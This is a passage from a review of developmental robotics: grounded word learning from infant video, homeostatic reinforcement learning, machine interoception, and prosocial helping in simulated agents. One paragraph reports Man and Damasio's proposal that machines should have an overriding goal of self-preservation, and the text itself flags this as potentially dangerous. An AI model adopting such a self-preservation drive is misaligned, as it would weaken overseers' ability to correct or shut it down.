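The earliest well-known example is *Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, by Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024). They trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one Australian boy, Sam, between the ages of six months and just over two years. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024) puts this at about 1% of his waking hours, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. The model learned to give similar codes to frames and phrases that occurred together, and different codes to those that didn't. When it had to choose which of four pictures from Sam's recordings matched a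 word, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of isolated objects, it was right only about 35% of the time.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used far more material, 863 hours of video from 31 children. They also trained the same kinds of model on roughly the same amount of other data. The models were tested on matching words and sentences with pictures, where guessing scores 50%. The researchers also measured how closely the words in each dataset matched what was in view, from 0 (no better than random pairs) to 1.

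| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Model that matches pictures with text | Model that generates text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Parents often talk about things the child isn't looking at, or that happened earlier. Lin and colleagues conclude that current models depend on the close match between words and pictures in captioned data. They tested this by attaching captions to the wrong photographs. When all the captions were wrong, the models' scores dropped to chance.

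But when three quarters of the captions were wrong, the matching model still scored 61.2%, well above its score with the infants' videos. A model can evidently learn a fair amount from a minority of good examples. Either good examples are much rarer in the infants' videos, or something else makes those videos hard to learn from, such as motion blur, odd angles or the same few rooms repeated.

Lin and colleagues suggest that better models would follow gaze and pointing, keep track of things mentioned earlier, and connect words with actions and their effects. These proposals are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test them. An infant also touches objects, hears tone of voice and gets a response when she babbles. The models' failure shows that they can't learn from this video as an infant learns from her life, but it doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

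The Princeton First 1,000 Days project recorded children much more densely, for 12 to 14 hours a day. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026, not yet peer reviewed) trained a separate learner on the speech around each of eight children. That came to 1,900 to 6,600 hours per child, or roughly 6 to 27 million words. Each learner received its speech day by day, in the original order. At the end of each simulated day, it also replayed a selection of earlier speech, drawn more often from recent days, to imitate how sleep may help memory.

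The learners first divided the sound into short units, which came to correspond to English speech sounds, and then learned to predict which unit comes next. When a learner could reliably predict a sequence, it stored that sequence in a dictionary. Each learner acquired thousands of words this way, and its vocabulary grew at a similar pace to that of the child whose home had supplied the speech. The words emerged without anyone telling the learner where one ended and the next began.

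It did not learn what the words mean, however. The learner had no vision and no body, and it could store "ball" without any connection to balls. The children's scores came from their parents' monthly reports of which words they understood or said. Raviv and colleagues therefore compare children who use words with a system that recognises the words' sound patterns. They also account for differences between the children by varying the amount of replay, the number of updates per hour and the learning rate. They describe each child's progress with a curve that has only two adjustable parameters, the age at which the child knew half the words and the steepness of growth. Varying the learner's settings therefore leaves a lot of room for a good fit.

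The input was also cleaner than what the children heard. The researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and used a speech synthesiser to read the transcripts aloud, which removed echoes and background noise. The study provides good evidence that ordinary household talk contains enough regularity to learn words as sounds, but it doesn't show how a learner would find those words in the original noisy speech.

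### Robots trained on large sets of demonstrations

The robots that now perform best in ordinary homes learn very differently from infants. Engineers typically start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to copy the actions of people who operate robots by remote control. The result is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) combined about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes with data from other robots and from the internet. Robots trained on this data could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Tinker's crane robot, by comparison, deals with two objects in an empty arena.

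The difference in data is just as large. In *GEN-0* (2025), the company Generalist reported training on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects. An infant who is awake for 12 hours a day has fewer than 9,000 waking hours by her second birthday, about a thirtieth as many, and she spends only some of them handling things. The comparison is rough because it doesn't account for how evolution has prepared her body and brain.

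Copying also has limits that practice can reduce. A network trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples of how to recover from mistakes. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot which also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections completed some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, more than twice as fast. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a sequence in which engineers train a model on broad data, refine it with demonstrations, and then improve it using the outcomes of its own actions. Developmental robotics starts with that last stage, which industrial robots reach only after much copying.

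### Efficiency, performance and understanding

Claims that infants or robots learn "better" often confuse performance with data efficiency. Performance is how well a learner does a task, and the large models do household tasks far better than any robot in the developmental studies described here. Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Infants are more data-efficient, but robots modelled on them don't automatically share this advantage.

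The crane robot learned to follow 120 new commands after practising only 60, but it needed 60,000 trials, or about 1,000 for each practised command if they came up equally often. A two-year-old would need far fewer than 1,000 attempts to learn to push a red cone. Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that learning was slow and suggest giving the robot basic movements and visual categories before it starts learning language, as infants have when they start.

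Understanding is harder to measure, because a learner can perform well either by understanding or by having seen many similar cases. One sign of understanding is that the learner can predict what will happen when it can no longer check. Tinker and colleagues let a fully trained robot see the arena for a single step, then replaced its sensations with its own predictions. Told to touch the top of a yellow pillar, it imagined the scene accurately enough to succeed. The same robot halfway through training went after an object that wasn't there. This is only one example, but it shows that the trained robot had linked words to expectations about objects and movements, which is part of what Harnad asked for in describing the symbol grounding problem.

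Large models trained without a body can also pass tests meant to measure whether words connect to the world. On the picture-matching test that Lin and colleagues used, existing models trained on huge collections of images and text scored between about 79% and 93%. With enough captioned data, a model can therefore match words with pictures without having a body. But captions rarely contain other kinds of knowledge, such as how hard to push a cone so that it slides without tipping over. Researchers could test for this knowledge by changing the cone's weight without changing its appearance. A robot that understands pushing should notice the difference at first contact and adjust, while one that has only learned what pushing usually looks like will probably knock the cone over.

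## Bodily needs as a source of value

The crane robot learned what "push red cone" means, but it pushed cones because researchers rewarded it for obeying. Curiosity gives a robot a motive of its own. Animals also have innate drives such as hunger and pain, and they can learn to value whatever relieves these drives.

### Value systems in Edelman's robots

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues explored this idea with the Darwin series, simulated and physical robots controlled by models of the brain. Darwin III, a simulation, had a movable eye and a jointed arm. Its value system became active when light fell near the centre of the eye. At first the eye moved at random. Whenever a movement brought a light closer to the centre, the value signal strengthened the connections that had just been active, so the eye learned to follow moving lights.

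In simplified form, the strength w of a connection changes by

Δw = ηVxy,

where x and y are the activities of the neurons at its two ends, η is the learning rate and V is the value signal. If V is zero, nothing changes, however active the neurons are. Because the signal is uniform, it carries no information about which movement was right. The useful connections change because they were the active ones.

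In this scheme, designers fix what sets off the value signal. In *Plasticity in Value Systems and Its Role in Adaptive Behavior*, Sporns, Almássy and Edelman (2000) also let the connections into the value system change, so that learned cues came to trigger it. Some robots in the series picked up metal blocks and "tasted" them by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Suppose a good taste triggers the value signal from the start and striped blocks always taste good. The neurons that respond to stripes are active when the signal arrives, so their connections to the value system grow stronger. Eventually the sight of stripes triggers the signal before the robot tastes the block, and stripes can then give value to whatever regularly precedes them.

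With a rule as simple as the one above, a cue could also stay valuable forever. Each sight of the stripes would trigger V and strengthen the connection, even after the blocks had stopped tasting good. Models that learn from errors in predicted reward avoid this, because when the expected taste is absent, the error is negative and weakens the connection.

The taste was arbitrary because it was not tied to any bodily need. Conductive blocks had no effect on the robot's battery, and the hundredth was worth as much as the first, whereas food becomes less valuable to an animal as it eats its fill.

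### Reward as the relief of a need

Homeostasis is the process that keeps internal states such as temperature near the levels the body needs, called set points. It relies on interoception, the sensing of those states. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a need creates a drive, and that animals learn to repeat actions that reduce it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a formula for reward.

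Let hᵢ be the level of internal variable i and hᵢ* its set point. The drive is the distance of the whole internal state from the set points,

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the constants n and m determine how steeply drive grows. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces drive,

r = β(D before − D after).

The factor β only sets the scale, and Keramati and Gutkin leave it out. The table uses a single variable, energy, with a set point of 0. Drive is the squared distance (n = 2, m = 1), β is 100 and one piece of food adds 0.1.

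| Energy before eating | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

The same food earns the agent 11 points, earns it 1 or loses it 1, depending on the state of its body. The formula also makes the agent cautious. At an energy of −0.6, a guaranteed piece of food earns 11 points, while a coin toss between no food and a double portion earns 0 or 20, which averages 10.

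One need can reduce the reward for meeting another. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, reducing a food deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 1, before scaling, if the agent isn't thirsty. If it also has a water deficit of 4, its distance from the set points falls from 5 to about 4.47, so the same meal gives a reward of only 0.53. Keramati and Gutkin show that when n > m > 1, their formula produces this effect along with the caution and the greater reward for hungrier animals. With squared distance, thirst doesn't affect the reward for food.

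Their main mathematical result is that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and Dₜ for the drive after t steps. If the agent goes on living, its total discounted reward, leaving out β, is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises reward by minimising the discounted sum of its future deviations. This works only if γ is less than 1. Suppose one agent's drive goes from 1 to 0 and stays there, while another's rises from 1 to 4 and then drops to 0. Without discounting, both earn a total reward of 1, even though the second took a dangerous detour. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 1 but the second earns only 0.6.

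An agent that takes future deviations into account can also act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue every day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated this experiment, and their agents learned the same response from drive reduction alone. The agents already had the warming response built in and had to learn only when to use it.

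Many familiar behaviours do not look homeostatic, including obesity and drug-taking, the examples a reviewer gave in comments that eLife published with the paper. Keramati and Gutkin explain some overeating as a mistake in estimating reward. An animal can't wait for digestion to learn what a food is worth, so it judges by sensations in the mouth, and very palatable food can mislead it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a model of cocaine addiction that extends the theory to set points that can move. These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute. To test it, researchers have to measure the reward estimate or the set point independently of the behaviour they want to explain.

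### Simulated animals that feed themselves

Keramati and Gutkin's agents chose between a few ready-made actions. Naoto Yoshida, working with Kuniyoshi and others, asked whether an agent could learn to control its joints with bodily needs as its main source of reward. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of turning needs into reward and found that rewarding the reduction in drive worked best. One possible reason is that if an agent receives a penalty equal to its drive at every step, penalties accumulate for as long as it is hungry. An agent that hasn't yet learned to find food can therefore reduce its total penalty by dying early. If the reward is the reduction in drive, the agent receives no penalty for staying equally hungry, only for getting hungrier.

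*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, the full study, appeared in *Neural Networks* in 2024. Its simulated agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal states, because they had to move to reach food. Their behaviour depended on those states, and one version used camera images. The agents needed no separate rewards for walking, finding food or choosing what to eat.

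Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, examined what such agents eat over a long time. Their simulated animal had four legs and eight motorised joints, and needed two nutrients, red and blue. It lived in a walled arena with ten food balls of each colour, and sensed its posture, the distance to nearby balls and its two nutrient levels. It died if either level reached −1 or +1, so it could die from overeating as well as starvation. Each ball raised its nutrient by 0.1, and each level fell by 0.00015 every 0.05 seconds. One ball lasted about 33 seconds, and an animal that stopped eating at its set point would starve in about five and a half minutes. A full run lasted 50 minutes, long enough to use up the nutrients from about 90 balls of each colour.

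The reward used squared distance and a factor of 100, as in the table. To make training easier, Yoshida and colleagues also subtracted small penalties for tilting the body and using the motors. These penalties weren't negligible. If every motor applied a torque of 1, moving lowered the reward by 0.004 points per step. Getting hungrier lowered it by about 0.003 per step for an animal at −0.1 in one nutrient, and by 0.018 at −0.6. The animal's upright posture is a poor example of emergence because the researchers rewarded it directly, and walking to food is a better one.

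They then tested how the animals coped with an unbalanced diet. Biologists have found that species do this differently. An animal that needs 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate can't hit both targets exactly if its only food contains twice as much protein as carbohydrate. The table shows three ways it could compromise.

| Compromise | Protein and carbohydrate eaten | How the simulated body processed nutrients |
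|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the combined target | 12 and 6 | It used up and replenished each nutrient separately |
| Exceed one target by as much as it misses the other | 13.3 and 6.7 | It converted a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other |
| Regulate carbohydrate and ignore protein | 20 and 10 | It discarded any excess of one nutrient at once |

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns by changing the animal's metabolism while keeping the reward function the same. This extends the idea of embodiment from the skeleton to body chemistry. But they could also change the pattern by giving one need more weight in the reward, so an animal's diet alone doesn't show whether its metabolism or its priorities are unusual.

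Another 2024 study, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, applied the method to a physical robot. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues cite it as evidence that the framework can work outside simulation. Other researchers have found that needs can also produce planning. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), which again penalised movement, agents learned to stock up where resources were scarce.

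### Giving a machine something to lose

When a simulated animal starves, a number reaches −1 and the program starts a new run. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that a machine needs a body it can really damage. They ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and propose that it should have an overriding goal of its own, to preserve itself. (Self-preservation can make a machine dangerous, a problem for a later section.)

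Engineers usually protect robots with rigid, sturdy parts. Man and Damasio propose soft materials with many embedded sensors, which would register pressure, stretching and tearing in fine detail. The robot would learn to connect these internal signals with what it sees and hears, so that it would come to associate a sharp edge with possible damage. They think such a machine could behave more intelligently in unfamiliar surroundings and might have an equivalent of feeling.

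Man and Damasio later tested the value of vulnerability with Hartmut Neven in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and made it vulnerable by letting the digits raise or lower its learning rate. Recognising a digit correctly helped the network regulate its own functioning. The vulnerable network coped better when the correct labels changed over time. However, being able to vary the learning rate is an advantage when old knowledge goes out of date, and engineers could give a network that ability without making it vulnerable. The result therefore supports self-regulation more clearly than the claim that an agent needs something at stake.

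Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that curiosity itself might develop from the need to stay alive. An agent with a memory, living in changing surroundings, might learn to explore because agents that explore find food. If so, designers wouldn't have to decide that novelty is good. No experiments have tested this proposal yet. One test would be whether a well-fed agent still explores, and whether it stops when exploration no longer helps it survive.

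### What counts as machine interoception

A phone with a battery gauge monitors itself, but it clearly doesn't have needs in the sense that interests Man and Damasio. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) lists three properties that internal states should have. They should be separate from the outside world, though it can influence them through a boundary such as skin. They should also be relatively stable because the agent regulates them, and they should be the agent's primary source of reward. The cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby had already defined survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within bounds.

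*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) adds requirements that researchers can measure. A machine must track its own condition, keep it within bounds despite disturbances, and change its subgoals when its condition changes. It must also estimate its own uncertainty and use the estimate to adjust how it learns or explores. Yoshida's simulated animals appear to meet every requirement except the last.

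Candia-Rivera also suggests how a working robot could combine its needs with an assigned task:

r = r_task − λc,

where c is the cost of its internal deviations and λ is their weight. He suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. A subtraction can't guarantee that, though. If the deviation costs 5 and λ is 1, a task worth 10 points is still worth doing. To rule this out, designers would have to make the cost grow without limit or forbid the robot to enter certain states at all.

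### Who chooses the set points?

People chose the needs in every one of these systems, although bodily needs are supposed to free a machine from goals that people impose. In the social robots described in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a drive has no effect on behaviour until it reaches an activation level set in advance. Designers also choose how a need affects behaviour. In Candia-Rivera's framework, a robot's internal state can change a "temperature" τ, which controls how random its choices are. If one action has an estimated value of 1 and another a value of 0, the robot picks the better one 73% of the time when τ is 1 and 98% of the time when τ is 0.25. As the battery runs down, a designer can have τ fall, which makes the robot cautious, or rise, which makes it adventurous. Both responses have a biological precedent, so designers can't decide between them just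 by copying biology.

One objection is that a robot's needs belong to its designer. The usual reply is that evolution set animals' needs, and we don't conclude that an animal's hunger belongs to somebody else. This is a good answer to the claim that a designed need can't be real. But hunger evolved because it helps animals avoid starving, whereas a designer can choose any set point for a robot's need, including one that does the robot no good.

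Keramati and Gutkin offer a way to make the choice less arbitrary. Drive can be defined as −ln p(h), where p(h) is the probability of finding a living organism in internal state h. If healthy animals vary around the set point in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then, apart from a constant,

−ln p(h) = (h − h*)² / 2σ².

This is again a squared distance, but the body determines the weights. A variable that normally varies half as much counts four times as much for the same deviation. Because σ has the same units as h, the result also doesn't depend on the choice of units, which was a problem for curious robots. A robot has no population of surviving ancestors, but engineers could estimate p from how similar robots fail, such as the temperatures at which their motors burn out.

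### When needs conflict

A household robot might have to recharge, cool its motors and replace a worn part while it still has housework to do. The drive formula adds these needs together to find the best compromise, which depends on the weight given to each need. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes an artificial agent modelled on desert lizards that balances temperature, energy, hydration, security and mating. The agent was more efficient and stable than one without interoception, and treated its needs more evenly. The researchers then made a "cautious" version that put security first. The same design can evidently produce quite different characters, depending on the priorities the researchers choose.

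The review by Yoshida and colleagues highlights an alternative to adding the needs together. Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to control the body. This worked better in complex surroundings, though designers still have to choose how the competition works.

### Regulation and feeling

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating when it falls below a set point, but hardly anyone thinks the thermostat feels cold. The agents described here can also learn, anticipate and balance several needs, but none of these abilities obviously gives them feelings. Candia-Rivera states that machines of this kind have no existential concern and that his framework doesn't imply subjective experience.

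Man and Damasio can reply that a thermostat goes on working in a freezing house, whereas a living body has to regulate its own state to survive. This is a real difference, but some ordinary machines also regulate states that they depend on. A laptop slows its processor when it gets too hot, which protects the part that does the regulating, and we don't suppose that it suffers in the heat. A defender could answer that the laptop measures only a few temperatures, while a soft body would provide rich signals from all over. That may matter, but nobody has shown how rich the signals would have to be, or how an observer could tell that feeling had begun.

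A need can shape what a machine learns to pursue whether or not the machine feels it. A different obstacle to growing lasting priorities from needs is that the reward disappears when the need is met, as with the agent that loses a point by eating at its set point. Parents, however, keep caring about a child who is safe and well fed. Supporters of the theory can say that a parent has a set point for the child's welfare and acts whenever it falls short. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, similarly suggest that people set themselves financial goals that work like set points. The formula then describes how someone pursues the goal, but it takes the set point as given. To explain parental care, the theory would have to show how another person's condition can become one of an agent's own needs.

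## Telling self from others, and learning to help

An agent must be able to tell another person from itself before that person's condition can become one of its own needs. Prediction offers a way to do this. When an infant moves her hand to her cheek, her brain can predict the touch from a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy. When her father strokes the same cheek, she has given no command and doesn't expect the touch. A good forward model therefore makes almost no error for her own touch and a large one for his.

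In *Predictive learning*, Nagai (2019) sorts what an infant encounters by how predictable it is. With practice, the infant's own body becomes almost perfectly predictable to her, while other people remain moderately predictable. Objects such as toys switch between these two levels because they are easier to predict while she is holding them.

The size of the prediction error isn't enough to tell self from others. If a baby's father strokes her cheek exactly every two seconds, she can soon predict the touch from its rhythm, while her own arm is hard to predict until she has learned to control it. A better criterion is whether knowing her motor commands improves the prediction, which transfer entropy from those commands to her skin would measure. Transfer entropy is zero for her father's strokes, however regular, as long as he ignores what she does, but it rises above zero if he responds to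 her movements, as parents do.

### From another person's touch to another person's mind

Kuniyoshi bases a hypothesis about development on this difference. Before birth, a fetus learns to predict the results of its own movements. After birth, other people's touches produce large prediction errors. To cancel them, the infant's brain forms a new circuit that sends "phantom" motor signals to the predictor, as if she had made the other person's movement herself. Switching between real and phantom signals lets her distinguish self from other.

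The new circuit has to reproduce another person's motor signals, and the easiest way is to reuse parts of the system that controls her own movements. Kuniyoshi suggests that this produces early imitation, because the reused system does not distinguish her actions from other people's. She then has to separate the two to achieve her own goals, which leads to self-awareness. Eventually she can use the circuit to work out what other people see and feel and why they act, which psychologists call theory of mind.

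His fetus simulations stop long before any of this. An infant can also cancel the error without phantom motor signals or a model of the other person's motor commands. When she sees a hand coming, she can predict the touch from sight alone, much as Roncone's iCub learned to link what it saw near its skin with touches.

### Matching other people's movements to one's own

Nagai and colleagues tested a different route to imitation. Their robot learned to link its motor commands with the hand movements it saw while interacting with a human carer. At first the robot saw too poorly to distinguish its own hand movements from similar ones by the carer, so it linked both to the same command. As its vision sharpened, it began to tell the two apart, but both stayed linked to that command. Seeing the carer move a hand therefore activated the robot's command for the same movement. This resembles mirror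 neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

The links between the carer's movements and the robot's commands formed only when the robot's vision developed during learning, so its initially blurred vision was a useful limit. They formed even though the carer didn't always imitate the robot. Nagai presents the experiment as a compromise between psychologists who think infants are born able to match other people's actions with their own and those who think they learn each match from experience. However, it can explain only how a learner matches movements that she sees herself make. Blurred vision can't help an infant to confuse her own smile with her mother's, because she doesn't see her own face.

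Helping someone also requires some idea of what they are trying to do. In another experiment, Nagai and colleagues trained a network to move a two-jointed robot arm to one of two targets along one of three paths. After 10,000 rounds of training, the network distinguished the targets but not the paths, and after 200,000 it reproduced both. Nagai explains that missing the target produces a larger prediction error than taking the wrong path, so the network corrects that error first. Infants likewise often copy the goal of an action before they copy how it was done.

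### Helping to reduce prediction error

At 14 months, infants will pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped and hand it over without being asked or rewarded. In *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014) proposed that an infant who sees someone fail experiences a prediction error and completes the action to eliminate that error.

They built a system that watches sequences of actions, such as taking a ball from a table and putting it in a box, and records which step usually follows which. When the next step is late, the system computes

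PE = P(1 − e^(−n))(1 − e^(−d)),

where P is the probability of the step it expects, n is the number of times it has seen that step and d is how late the step is. Until the step is late, PE is zero. If PE rises above 0.6, the system performs the expected step itself. With P = 0.8 and n = 4, and with time measured in seconds, this happens after a delay of about 1.4 seconds. If the system has seen the step only once, PE can never exceed 0.51, so it does nothing. Although Baraglia and colleagues call PE a prediction error, it measures how confidently the system expected something that has not happened yet.

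The system was tested in a simulation that represented actions and objects as symbols. It was trained on successful actions and then shown failures, for example because an object was out of reach. After training on 14 sequences four times each, it acted in 55% of the failures but helped in only 19%. With the least training (four sequences, once each), it acted in about 10% and never helped. When the well-trained system acted without helping, it had usually predicted the next step correctly, but that step wasn't what the person needed. For example, a system that predicts someone will grasp a ball they can't reach will grasp the ball itself, when the person needs it passed to them.

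Nagai describes a physical robot that uses the same principle. It first learned to push a toy car and to cover a marker. A person then stretched out an arm to push the car but couldn't reach it, and the robot pushed it. The researchers had designed the individual actions, such as reaching and pushing, but had not given the robot a reward for helping.

Nagai states that an infant who helps in this way has no intention of helping. The robot can't take the other person's point of view either, so if the person tried to pull the car towards himself, the robot would pull it towards its own body. In *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots*, Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2015) contrast their hypothesis with explanations based on emotional contagion, in which one individual catches another's feelings. They had earlier pointed out that 18-month-olds will help a sphere with no human-like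 body, and that some autistic children help people to reach things almost as well as other children do. This is evidence against explaining helping by a kind of empathy that depends on matching bodies, but it doesn't show that prediction error is the motive, since a child might think the sphere has wishes and feelings.

Concern for another person should depend on how that person is doing, but the robot's behaviour doesn't. It would finish the action of someone who has mistaken bleach for water, and it would ignore a baby who cries at the same time every evening, because the crying is predictable. It could also eliminate its prediction error by learning to expect failure. Baraglia and colleagues trained their system only on successful actions, but if it kept learning from a person who never manages to open a door, it would come to predict that the door stays shut and stop helping, even though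 that person needs help most.

The idea still has practical value, because a robot that hands over the right tool is useful whether or not it cares about the person. *Affordance-based altruistic robotic architecture for human–robot collaboration* applied the idea to a humanoid robot that infers what people are trying to do from the actions that nearby objects allow.

### Making another agent's need count

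In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tried to connect helping directly to need. They gave simulated agents the homeostatic reward described in the previous section and tested what it takes for one agent to feed another. The first of their three environments imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

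The researchers compared four conditions, with 20 training runs in each. In two of them, they coupled the agents by defining the Possessor's drive as

D = D_own + wD_partner, with w = 0.5.

| Condition | Does the Possessor sense the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely passed food, and episodes were short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
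| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It passed food often, and episodes were long |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It passed food mainly when the Partner needed it, and episodes were long |

In the second environment, the Partner is trapped at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other. The Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it to the Partner and pass it over. Each agent's energy now varies continuously and falls by 0.003 per step. As in the earlier example of a single meal, food adds 0.1 to energy, and the drive is the squared distance between energy and a set point of 0.

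To see how the coupling affects a decision, suppose the Possessor's energy is −0.2 and the Partner's is −0.6, and ignore the small loss per step. If the Possessor eats, its own drive falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so it earns 0.03 before scaling. If it passes the food, the Partner's drive falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Half of that reduction counts towards the Possessor's reward, so passing earns it 0.055, more than eating. With w = 0, passing earns nothing. A Possessor at −0.2 that looks only one step ahead will pass the food whenever the Partner's energy is below −0.35. If the two are equally hungry, it will feed itself.

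In the third environment, both agents move freely on a plane. An agent can't move if its energy falls below −0.7, and accidents occasionally reduce its energy to that level, so each agent sometimes needs the other to bring it food. In one example with affective empathy, an agent collected a food pellet, returned to its immobilised partner and fed it until it could move again.

Without coupling, agents did not learn to help in either mobile environment. Sensing the partner's hunger was not enough, even where an agent might later need help itself. This result depends partly on the reward formula. When the Partner starves, the episode ends for the Possessor too, but the formula does not penalise this, and a well-fed agent has little drive left to reduce. If the researchers had rewarded agents for every step they survived, a purely selfish Possessor might have learned to keep its Partner alive.

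### Reading a partner's expression

In these experiments, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's true internal state. Yoshida and Man then removed this access in the food-sharing and row environments. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor could sense its own energy, so it could learn to decode that energy from its own expressions. It then applied the same decoder to the Partner's expressions.

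The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row environment, with 95% intervals. A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, sensing the expression itself | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, sensing the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
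| Full, sensing the expression itself | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, sensing the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A trained decoder clearly helped in the full condition. In the affective condition, the intervals overlap too much to be sure it did. Yoshida and Man were surprised that even an untrained decoder, with random settings, kept the Partner alive for longer, and they leave the explanation open. With 20 runs, the wide intervals imply a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, so some runs probably went very well while others failed. A random decoder may happen to produce a reading that improves whenever the Partner eats, and the Possessor would then learn to feed it without knowing how hungry it is.

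The method also relies on both agents expressing their energy in exactly the same way, which is reasonable for two monkeys but not for a robot and a person. Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, studied two agents whose bodies respond differently. The agents observed the same things and took turns proposing labels for the emotions involved. The listener tended to accept a label if it fit its own internal state at least as well as its current label. The agents came to agree on emotion categories even when their internal signals differed systematically, but they agreed mainly on the labels and much less in how they represented what they sensed. The Possessor also has a harder task than agreeing on a word for hunger, because it has to judge how hungry someone is.

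Yoshida and Man's agents learn to read expressions, and they learn when and how to deliver food across the row. Although Yoshida and Man describe empathy as something the agents can learn, only the helping behaviour is emergent. The agents care whether the Partner is hungry because the researchers built in the coupling and chose its weight. An earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), describes the coupling as a hypothetical term that the researchers introduced into the reward function, and concludes that helping requires some motive beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

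Even so, the coupled agent comes closer to concern than the robot with the toy car, because it responds to need and will feed a Partner that isn't attempting anything. It is unclear whether it would still help if it had an easier way to relieve its own drive. People can look away from someone in need, but the Possessor can't stop the Partner's hunger from counting toward its own drive. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson had participants watch a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and asked if they would take her place. Those who felt mainly distress tended to leave if leaving was easy, while those who felt sympathy for her tended to help anyway. Researchers could give the Possessor a similar choice by adding a place where it can't perceive the Partner and the Partner's hunger no longer affects its drive.

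### Artificial pain

Yoshida and Man's coupling exists from the start, but Minoru Asada thinks a robot might develop something like it. In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019), he proposes starting with a robot that has a nervous system for pain. Through a mirror system like the one in Nagai's experiment, the robot would come to feel pain when it sees others in pain. Empathy and compassion would develop from this, followed by a simple morality. Eventually, the robot could be a moral agent and deserve moral consideration itself.

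Asada's proposal relies on the brain having two pathways for pain. One registers a pain's location, strength and type. The other makes it unpleasant and motivates a response. In a 2004 brain-imaging study, people who knew that a loved one was in pain showed activity in regions associated with the unpleasantness, but not in those that register the sensation. The robot would first learn to relieve its own pain, for example by rubbing the sore spot, and would remember what painful situations look like. When it later saw someone in a similar situation, its mirror system would activate the unpleasant part of the pain, and the robot would use its memories to choose a way to help.

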